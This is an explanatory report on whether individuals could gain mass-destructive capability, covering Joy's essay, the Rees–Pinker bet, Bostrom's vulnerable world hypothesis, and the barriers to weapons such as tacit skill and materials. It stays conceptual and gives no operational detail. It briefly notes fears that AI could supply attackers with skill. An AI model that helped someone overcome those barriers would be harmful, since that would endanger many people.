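# How much destruction one person can cause: physical possibility, the offence-defence balance and catastrophic risk

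## The question and the terms it needs

This report asks how much destruction one person can cause. For most of history, a lone attacker could kill at most a few hundred people, and killing more took an army or a state. Since about 2000, some scientists and technologists have argued that this limit is rising, mainly because of advances in biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and that one person may someday be able to kill millions. Sceptics reply that practical obstacles will continue to prevent this, or that almost nobody with the necessary skill would want to do it.

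The question can be read as predictive or normative. The predictive question is whether, as knowledge grows and prices fall, the harm one person can do rises toward the limit set by physics. Evidence about nature, costs and skills can help answer it. The normative question is whether a society should allow anyone that much power and, if not, what it may do to stop people from getting it. Answering the predictive question does not settle the normative one. Someone may accept that the capacity for harm is rising and still judge that the surveillance needed to contain it would be worse than the risk. It is also possible to doubt that the danger will ever arrive and still hold that no private person is entitled to a weapon that could wipe out a city's population.

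Both readings depend on what an individual can do. Destructive capability is the largest harm an actor could deliberately cause with the knowledge, materials and help within reach. The definition excludes accidents and ignores motive, so a virologist who would never hurt anyone may have far more destructive capability than a violent man with a rifle. A person's capability increases when he can hire an expert, join a group or consult a machine for knowledge he lacks.

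An actor is whoever makes the choice, whether one person, a group of five, a company or a state. An actor has access to a means of destruction if they have enough skill, money, time and materials for it. Access therefore depends on the actor, and a missile submarine is accessible only to a few governments. Catastrophe has no agreed threshold. A well-known bet on the subject, described below, set it at a million casualties from a single event, which is a convenient minimum, though human extinction would be roughly eight thousand times as large.

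### Possible, known and affordable

Arguments about destructive power often confuse what the laws of nature allow, what somebody knows how to do, and what one person can afford to do. DNA sequencing shows the difference. It has always been physically possible to read a person's complete DNA, but nobody knew how until late in the 20th century. When an international project published the first draft of the human genome, around 2001, the work had a budget of $3bn, which no individual could have paid. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article by the British astronomer and the Harvard cognitive scientist, put the price of sequencing one genome at under $1,000. The price had fallen by a factor of about three million, though the original budget also paid for working out the methods.

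In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a reaction they had thought negligible contributed heavily. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed. The larger explosion had always been physically possible, but a group of outstanding scientists did not know it. Nielsen describes such capabilities as "latent in nature". He adds that physicists had examined in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and had correctly concluded that it would not.

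Knowledge of nuclear weapons has since spread well beyond the governments that first acquired it. Nielsen reports that at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own, prompted by a published interview with an American weapons designer. The main obstacle to building a weapon is getting fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. In Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026), Annie Jacobsen, who has written books on nuclear and biological war, adds that a nuclear arsenal also needs missiles, bombers or submarines to deliver it, which only states have. A nuclear weapon is therefore physically possible, and how to make one is largely known, but one person still cannot get the materials and delivery systems needed.

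Physical possibility limits what anyone can do. Within that limit, a person must also know how to do something and be able to afford it, and either condition can be met without the other. A means of mass killing might be cheap and simple but harmless for now because no one has discovered it. Nielsen calls such a discovery a "recipe for ruin". The worry that such recipes exist lies behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance changes greatly.

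The two examples also suggest that no general law raises individuals' destructive capability toward the ceiling. The price of sequencing collapsed because medicine and industry wanted cheaper sequencing, while governments have deliberately kept fissile material out of private hands. Whether one person's destructive capability rises quickly or hardly at all depends in large part on the kind of obstacle and on whether anyone has a reason to maintain it.

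Biology worries people because its obstacles look more like those of sequencing. Rees and Pinker contrast the elaborate, conspicuous equipment that a nuclear weapon requires with the small-scale tools of biotechnology, which hundreds of laboratories and a growing number of hobbyists use for good reasons. Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. How much harm a harmful use causes also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack relative to defending. Analysts often measure this balance by comparing the costs of attack and defence.

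Nielsen believes that the prediction is coming true. On his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten the human species. By 1960 they plausibly could, by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost. He offers this curve as an aid to intuition, not as a measurement. His claim about 2026 has the least evidence, because no small group has yet done anything comparable with biology, whereas two world wars and the nuclear build-up support his claims about the earlier dates.

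### How the worry arose

The best-known statement of the worry is Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. The essay drew replies from members of Congress, Nobel laureates and theologians, partly because Joy had cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist.

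Joy contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies of the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote. Some of their products could also copy themselves, so the damage could be far out of proportion to the effort behind it. He coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and predicted "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

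In the terms above, Joy predicted that affordability would stop mattering and that anyone who knew how would be able to act. So far, "knowledge alone" has not been enough. Written information does not give a reader the practised skill that laboratory work requires, and *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that still make a lone attack with an epidemic virus very unlikely. Joy was closer to right about materials, which have become much easier to obtain.

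Joy also answered the normative question: humanity should give up whole lines of research, which he called relinquishment. His model was the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. As Joy told it, the country had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to duplicate, so its own work could end up arming rogue states and terrorists. This reasoning depends on discovery being harder than copying, so that a state that develops a weapon first may make it easier for everyone else to build.

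Martin Rees, later president of the Royal Society, brought the subject to a wider public in 2003 with *Our Final Hour*, published in Britain as *Our Final Century*. Rees argued that modern technology puts human survival in far greater danger than most people realise. *Wired* had begun a series of "long bets" in 2002, and Rees staked $1,000 that by 2020 a case of bioerror or bioterror would have "killed a million people" (quoted from the book in Hennessy's View, *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*). By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack.

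The terms on the Long Bets website differ a little, predicting a million casualties from a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Casualties ideally included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, and excluded indirect deaths. Rees reasoned that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists and also about "individual weirdos with the mindset of the people who now design computer viruses", as quoted by Ridley, a science writer and friend of both bettors. He expected governments to enforce any rules roughly as well as they enforce drug laws.

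Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400 to go to charity. He argued that people overrate disasters they can easily imagine, and that pessimists have an undeserved reputation for seriousness. As further evidence, he listed two successful bioterror attacks: one by the Rajneeshee cult, which caused 751 cases and no deaths, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The bet's threshold was more than a thousand times the number of cases in the Rajneeshee attack. He also thought that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.

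Rees mainly disputed the relevance of the record. In their joint article, both men accept that catastrophes of this kind have a "thick tail", meaning that very large events are unlikely but not astronomically so. Rees argued that the rare extremes in such a distribution dominate the total risk, and that many quiet years are little evidence about them. Pinker replied that complex plots by lone geniuses tend to fail through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance. They differ over how much comfort to take from the absence of a disaster, which a single bet was unlikely to resolve.

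Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. Ridley counts about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on the virus's origin. If it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, Rees had won. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once that the evidence was too weak and postponed settling the bet.

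In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet. According to Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin of COVID-19 was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that the criterion and the deadline came from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The question, created by a user named Tamay, resolved "No" on 2 January 2025, in Pinker's favour.

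By then neither man thought the rule was a very good guide to the truth. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6 and wrote in his letter that winning would not settle the scientific question. Ridley thought Rees deserved to win but would lose the money because of bureaucratic inertia, since most of the eleven agencies had never expressed an opinion. Later evidence has not settled the question. Within weeks of the deadline the CIA, which is not a health agency, concluded with low confidence that the virus probably came from a laboratory (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). A poll of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) described in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* still favoured a natural origin.

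Even a proven leak would be little evidence of what one person can do on purpose. It would be bioerror by an institution with trained staff and public money, and destructive capability covers only deliberate harm. Rees's prediction about individuals was that thousands or millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe by 2020. The absence of a deliberate attack does not refute it. Very few people may be capable, as the barriers in *Dual Use AI Capabilities* would suggest, or more may be capable but not want to try. The second explanation is closer to the view of David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The two explanations have very different implications for what happens when the barriers fall.

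In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, used Joy's phrase "A surprising and terrible empowerment" as the title of the section on misuse for destruction in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He had read Joy's essay when it came out, and he calls the issues it raised "surprisingly prescient". He rejects relinquishment as too pessimistic. He fears that AI will supply the skill to people who so far have had only the motive. He also explains why individuals matter when states are so much stronger. An actor who wants to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the main risk of that comes from the strongest actors. Destruction does not require that kind of strength if it is much harder to defend against than to cause, and the danger then comes from the most numerous actors, who are likely to be small.

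## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the argument behind it

Amodei's fear about small actors rests on the assumption that, as a fact of nature, some kinds of destruction take few resources to cause and are hard to defend against. People can only find out whether this is true by doing research that might reveal how to cause such destruction. Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, built a theory around this predicament in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn.

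Each ball in Bostrom's urn is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since no society has chosen its inventions with much care. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His closest historical parallel is the European technology of ocean travel and conquest, which was ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though they had not invented it.

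### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a pioneer of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

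Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists were bound to make it too. Few would stop publishing if he asked them to without explaining why, and explaining would spread the knowledge. Suppose he won over Albert Einstein and then President Roosevelt, as he did in reality, and the government banned nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. The students and professors who had lost their work would speculate about the reason. Some would guess it, and a few of those would tell colleagues in order to impress them, or publish it because they thought the ban was wrong. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

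Removing the materials would be no easier than keeping the secret. A government could ban glass production and confiscate batteries, but glass and metal are everywhere, and people would hide some. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious would destroy many cities, and that governments would resort to constant police raids and on-the-spot executions to enforce the ban. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. People would still remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

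In reality, nobody in 1933 knew how hard a nuclear weapon would be to make. Physicists found out by doing the research, so if it had been easy, they would have learned this too late to leave the subject alone. The story is a reason to think that a society would cope very badly with weapons of mass destruction that were easy to make, but it isn't evidence that such weapons are possible.

### The hypothesis in its exact form

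Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

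- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Every state tries to prevent murder, for example, and murders still happen.
- **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably gets countries to cooperate when they believe that their vital security is at stake.
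- **Diverse motives.** Many actors mainly pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

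He also describes a separate version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction. He chose a lower threshold here because he wanted to know when the consequences would be bad enough to justify drastic changes to policing and government, and he thinks disasters well short of extinction would be. Even so, his threshold is more than a thousand times the million casualties in Rees's bet. If a lone attacker killed ten million people, the death toll would be far higher than in any previous attack by one person but still far below the threshold.

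The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. People might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time, and Bostrom thinks that only much stronger policing and global governance, including close surveillance of individuals, would provide general protection. A period of vulnerability can also end if someone develops an affordable defence or people lose the ability to build the weapon.

### How easy and how destructive

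The danger from individuals is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under present conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more harm each use does, the fewer people need to be capable of it for the vulnerability to exist. Bostrom explains this trade-off with imaginary cases.

In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would definitely be a vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom doubts that this would qualify, because most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar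 team also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. This would qualify, because only one group in the world would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks that civilisation would probably last no more than a few years.

The verdicts differ because the number of successful attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion people varies so much. As a rough estimate, it would take 240 attacks that each destroyed a city of five million, but only one with the biological agent. With the small devices, it would take 24,000 attacks if each killed 50,000 people, and each attack would require a year's work by five people. These figures cover only deaths. Attackers might cross the economic threshold much sooner, because people would abandon cities that nobody had yet attacked.

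In the world of easy nukes, each person can destroy roughly one city, but no individual can devastate civilisation. Devastation follows because many people have that capability and a small share of them, the 240 attackers, use it independently. Bostrom argues that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. His conclusion therefore depends on the number of willing people as well as on what each can do, and he assumes that number instead of measuring it.

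### Dangers that do not depend on individuals

Bostrom describes three other types of vulnerability. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. His example, "safe first strike", changes a few facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, many of them on submarines, that would probably have survived an attack and allowed retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missiles easier to destroy, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation, and mutual fear could have led to all-out war.

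In a Type-2b vulnerability, the harm comes from a great many actors who each have an incentive to do a little damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary people and businesses pursuing money and convenience might have caused warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that causes accidental devastation once the technology is discovered. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter, although analysis had put the chance of this at practically zero. Bostrom reserves the category for cases of bad luck, in which the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

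The hypothesis could therefore be true even if lone attackers never become very dangerous, because governments or consumers might devastate civilisation without anyone wanting to. So the poor record of past bioterrorists, which Pinker stressed in his debate with Rees, is relevant only to the Type-1 danger.

### Five premises

Bostrom does not set out the case for danger from individuals as a numbered argument, but it needs five premises:

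1. Some means of killing on a catastrophic scale is physically possible.
2. Scientific inquiry will find it.
3. It will become cheap and simple enough for one person or a few people.
4. Someone with access to it will use it.
5. Defences will not stop it in time.

The argument works only if the same means of devastation satisfies all five. Nuclear arsenals are possible and well understood, but they have never been cheap. According to an estimate that Bostrom cites, the United States alone spent $5.8 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on the nuclear arms race. The fact that some means of devastation exists does not imply that a cheap one does.

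The high price of known weapons does not rule out a cheap one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) compares the cost of nuclear weapons with the cost of the energy they release. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20bn in 2023 dollars, but the energy in a one-kiloton explosion is worth only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. A large American thermonuclear bomb has cost only about $8,000 per kiloton of yield in 2023 dollars, including development. Nuclear weapons are therefore expensive because of the particular materials and processes they require, not the energy they release, and no known law guarantees that every equally powerful weapon would be as demanding to make.

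Because all five premises have to hold together, the conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. But that calculation covers a single technology, and the hypothesis covers everything that people will ever invent. If each major discovery had an independent 1 per cent chance of satisfying all five premises, the chance that at least one of a hundred discoveries would do so is about 63 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but two people can similarly agree that any particular discovery is almost certainly safe and still disagree about the hypothesis.

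Whether a weapon becomes affordable, whether anyone uses it and whether defences hold are largely questions of economics, psychology and policy. The claims that such a weapon is physically possible and that research will discover it are more abstract, and critics have attacked the claim about discovery in particular.

### What nature allows

Catastrophic weapons are clearly physically possible in the loosest sense. The superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilisation. But David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could not end civilisation today even if they wanted to. He said that deliberately unleashing every weapon would cause vast suffering, but that there would be survivors, who would resolve never to let it happen again. The two views are closer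 than they seem, because a war could kill far more than 15 per cent of humanity and still leave billions of survivors.

It is harder to know whether anything comparably destructive could also be simple. Nielsen's recipes for ruin would have to be both simple and nearly impossible to govern, and nobody knows of one. The main reason to take the possibility seriously is that nature has often surprised experts.

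The standard example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers had allowed for a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Bostrom compares this error with the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which Edward Teller had raised in 1942. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not happen, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 report, still called further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists were wrong about Castle Bravo's yield and not about the atmosphere.

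This shows only that leading scientists can misjudge physical outcomes, even in their own field and with every reason to be careful. The error was a factor of two and a half in a weapon that only a superpower could build, so it is not evidence that cheap weapons exist.

A more relevant example from Nielsen is Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen thinks this intuition was reasonable for someone who did not know the new physics. A few decades earlier, hardly anyone would have believed that pieces of inert material light enough to carry could destroy a city. The bomb brought an unexpected and entirely new kind of destruction, although using it still took the resources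 of a state.

Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium instead of silica to show that a simple recipe could exist without anyone suspecting it. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a single well-made spark might set off a blaze that consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which they could easily start the fire. Nielsen needs to show only that such a world is consistent with the laws of physics, and it is if the chemistry is right. He has checked the science only roughly.

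One objection is that if a catastrophe were easy to trigger, it would already have happened by chance, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen accepts this as a reasonable argument against disasters that nature could produce by chance. But even over billions of years, random processes have produced only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone who understands the system can search for a dangerous arrangement on purpose, which is how Nielsen says most new weapons are found. His reply removes one reason for confidence that there is no easy way to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think that there is one.

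He also corrects his own earlier view that the laws of physics and the current state of technology settle whether recipes for ruin exist. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters, which are a product of evolutionary history. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, building codes and a fire service. People can therefore change whether a given act would be catastrophic.

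### Whether inquiry will find it

Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out." This sounds like technological determinism, the view that people will eventually develop every technology they can. His later argument does not depend on that view. He says that even if every possible technology were certain to arrive, the order would still matter, because a protective technology might come before the danger it protects against. He calls the deliberate effort to bring this about differential technological development.

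He also rejects a common excuse for dangerous research, that somebody else will do it anyway. A scientist whose work didn't make a discovery happen any sooner would be wasting time and money. Work that does speed up a discovery can also make a danger arrive sooner, and even one month may matter when each month without a defence carries a substantial risk.

Nielsen goes further and denies that most discoveries are inevitable. The number of possible technologies grows exponentially with the number of parts in a device. A device with a hundred parts in a row, each one of ten kinds, could take 10^100 forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People could only ever try a tiny fraction of them. Nielsen concludes that nearly everything possible will remain uninvented, however long people search, which means that a black ball could stay in the urn forever.

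This is less reassuring if the dangerous technologies are basic ones, which need few earlier inventions, because Nielsen grants that their discovery may be close to inevitable. A recipe for ruin is by definition simple to carry out, and there are far fewer simple procedures than complicated ones, so researchers are more likely to come across any given simple one. But a procedure can be simple to carry out and still very hard to think of. Lighting a fire on the magnesium planet would take a moment, but the inhabitants would need advanced chemistry to know that they could.

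Researchers can also decide not to pursue dangerous work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they would spread unchecked, causing mass extinctions. Until recently, researchers were working towards some basic elements of mirror life. Many of them then jointly published a warning in *Science* and abandoned the research. This is evidence against determinism, though not very strong evidence, because the restraint is recent and has to hold in every laboratory that could do the work.

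Nielsen does not find his own argument reassuring. His main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks. He thinks it "very likely" that such systems could quickly uncover recipes that people would have taken centuries to find or would never have found. His judgement assumes that such recipes exist, which is the point in dispute.

Deutsch starts from a principle that seems to support Bostrom but applies equally to defences. Derek Sivers, in his notes on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), summarises its central idea as the claim that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can prevent people from achieving it. If a recipe for ruin were physically possible, only ignorance would keep people from finding it. Likewise, if physics permits a defence against some weapon, people can in principle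 learn to build it. The outcome then depends on which they learn first, and Deutsch does not think anyone can predict this.

His reason is that nobody can know today what people will discover later. In *Against Bayesianism*, a conversation with Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast the future of energy. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of energy. To predict that discovery, the forecaster would have had to make it first. This argument counts against Bostrom's claim that civilisation *will* at some point attain devastating capabilities, and equally against any certainty that it will not.

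Deutsch also thinks the urn is misleading. He told Patel that every white ball taken out leaves fewer black ones behind, because useful knowledge makes people better at dealing with danger. He points out that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out early humans, whereas today a threat of that kind would only mean higher taxes. He adds that this pattern is not a law of nature and that the next ball could still be black.

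If every new discovery carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, catastrophe becomes practically certain in the long run. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but falls by a tenth with each discovery, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however long research continues. Bostrom's hypothesis is therefore plausible if the danger from each new discovery holds steady or rises, but it may well be false if Deutsch is right about the urn and the danger shrinks quickly enough.

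Deutsch's evidence for such a decline is weaker than it looks, because asteroids and plagues are natural threats, and an asteroid does not change course to avoid a defence. The threats in Bostrom's argument come from people, who can adapt, and from science itself, which has added dangers as well as removing them. Patel put to Deutsch a related objection from the economist Tyler Cowen: destroying has become far cheaper than building, so what will happen when a new bomb costs $60,000? Deutsch replied that he saw no reason why people who are solving problems would not go on solving them, which does not address Cowen's point about cost. Deutsch does not dismiss the danger, however. When the journalist John Horgan asked what worried him most, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch named people with evil ideologies who hold weapons of mass destruction, and complained that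 nobody had a plan for defence against them.

Inquiry might, then, find a recipe for ruin if one exists. The arguments on either side do not establish that it will.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper in November 2018, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He acknowledged that the paper does not claim that the actual world is vulnerable. But he noticed that many people in the technology industry were making a similar claim, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. Hanson had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

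Bostrom quotes two people on whether the damage one person can do has grown over time. The writer Kevin Kelly asserted in 2012 that an individual working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. When he divided lethality by cost, however, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

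Sandberg's result bears directly on the premise that catastrophic weapons will become cheap. For most of history, more destructive weapons have also been more expensive, so they have mainly empowered states. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that in Bostrom's imaginary 1933, the same graph would have been flat until the day someone tried the glass and the battery. A single discovery could break the pattern without warning. The reply is sound, but anyone who uses it to dismiss the flat record can no longer cite past trends as evidence that the danger is growing. Hanson's demand for data is therefore a weaker objection to Bostrom than to people who claim that the trend is already visible, such as Nielsen with his curve of growing destructive power.

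Hanson's other objections concern what to do about unlikely disasters. He worries that extreme scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme but unlikely scenario that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. He also thinks policymakers handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to fears about nanotechnology. He suggests making institutions work better in general, so that people get the benefits of government with fewer of its drawbacks.

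Hanson criticises Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance because Bostrom considers them already well known. Hanson argues that a scholar who looks for new advantages of government in the distant future should also look for new disadvantages. The published paper does discuss some, including the possibility that a harmful ideology could permanently capture a world government. Bostrom also warns readers not to infer from his brevity that the opposing arguments are weak, and he gives no overall verdict on whether the changes would be desirable. This answers the charge that he ignored the drawbacks. It doesn't resolve Hanson's worry about weighing one speculative disaster against another, which applies to anyone who would change policy because of the hypothesis.

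### How vulnerable the world is

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He says his main contribution is a set of concepts for thinking about the future, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident, on the available evidence, that the hypothesis is false. This claim is modest enough that someone who thought the hypothesis had only a one-in-four chance of being true could accept it.

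Nielsen points out that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all the technologies that people could ever develop. Even a catastrophe would show only that devastation was possible, not that it had been close to inevitable. Without a test, he thinks, people rely on intuitions from their own training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, so they tend to expect more surprises than economists do. Nielsen admits that these intuitions are an unsatisfactory basis for belief.

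He calls a rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even in the semi-anarchic condition, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Many possible worlds fit neither hypothesis, including very dangerous ones, such as a world in which new technology brought a 30 per cent chance of devastation.

For this reason Nielsen later proposed asking "how vulnerable is the world?" instead of whether the hypothesis is true. This makes vulnerability a matter of degree, which changes with technology and institutions. The question is also easier to study, because researchers can estimate what a dangerous capability costs, how many people have it, how much harm one use would do and how fast defenders could respond, all without knowing what else remains to be invented.

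Bostrom treats destructiveness as a matter of degree when he considers a new technology that makes it easy for an average individual to kill at least a million people. He suggests that such a technology may be roughly as likely to allow one million deaths as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or the death of everyone alive. He offers this as a reasonable assumption under great uncertainty, with no data behind it. On that assumption, one person acting alone would cross his 15 per cent threshold only in the case where everyone dies, though a billion deaths would come close.

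## What keeps a possible weapon out of one person's hands

Nothing available today lets an average person easily kill a million people. The third premise of the argument is that some means of doing so will become cheap and simple enough for one person or a few to use. An attacker has to overcome at least seven barriers, and one of them could be enough to keep even a nearly free weapon out of reach.

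Knowledge is what people can write down about a weapon: that it is possible, how it works and what it requires. Nobody can take it back once it is in print. Texts do not convey hands-on skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge, such as seeing at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. People acquire this skill through practice, usually next to someone who already has it. Materials and equipment are physical, so governments can count, guard and license them, though equipment that thousands of legitimate laboratories use is hard to restrict.

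The remaining barriers are organisation, secrecy and time. Organisation means getting several people to cooperate on a plan that most would find repugnant. Secrecy means keeping the plan from police, colleagues and neighbours. Learning and failed attempts can take years, during which an attacker may run out of money, lose interest or get caught. Overcoming one barrier can raise another. For example, a group can recruit people with skills its founder lacks, but this makes secrecy harder because any recruit might talk.

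### Why the hardest barrier counts most

A person must overcome every barrier to make a weapon, so the number of people who can make one cannot exceed the number who can overcome the hardest barrier. Suppose a weapon needs a skill that 100,000 people have and a material that 1,000 people can get. At most 1,000 people can make it. If those 1,000 already know the design, publishing it would not increase the number of people who can make the weapon.

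The true number may be far below that ceiling, depending on how many people have both the skill and the material. If everyone who can get the material also has the skill, all 1,000 are capable. If skill and access were distributed independently and at random among 8 billion people, the expected number with both would be 100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.01, effectively nobody. The overlap is often closer to complete, because the same job can provide both. A laboratory trains its staff, gives them materials and equipment, and provides an innocent reason for using them.

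Now suppose a new tool gives everyone the skill. The number of capable people becomes 1,000, whatever the overlap was before. The tool makes no difference if the people with the material were already skilled, but if none of them were, it raises the total from zero to 1,000 and leaves access to the material as the only limit. A forecast of what more accessible knowledge or better teaching will do therefore needs an estimate of who already has everything else.

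This arithmetic is too simple because it assumes that each barrier is fixed, when people can make up for a lack of talent with patience or pay for help. But the arithmetic still explains why the history of nuclear weapons has differed so much from what people expected when they learned how easily the design could spread.

### A bomb on paper

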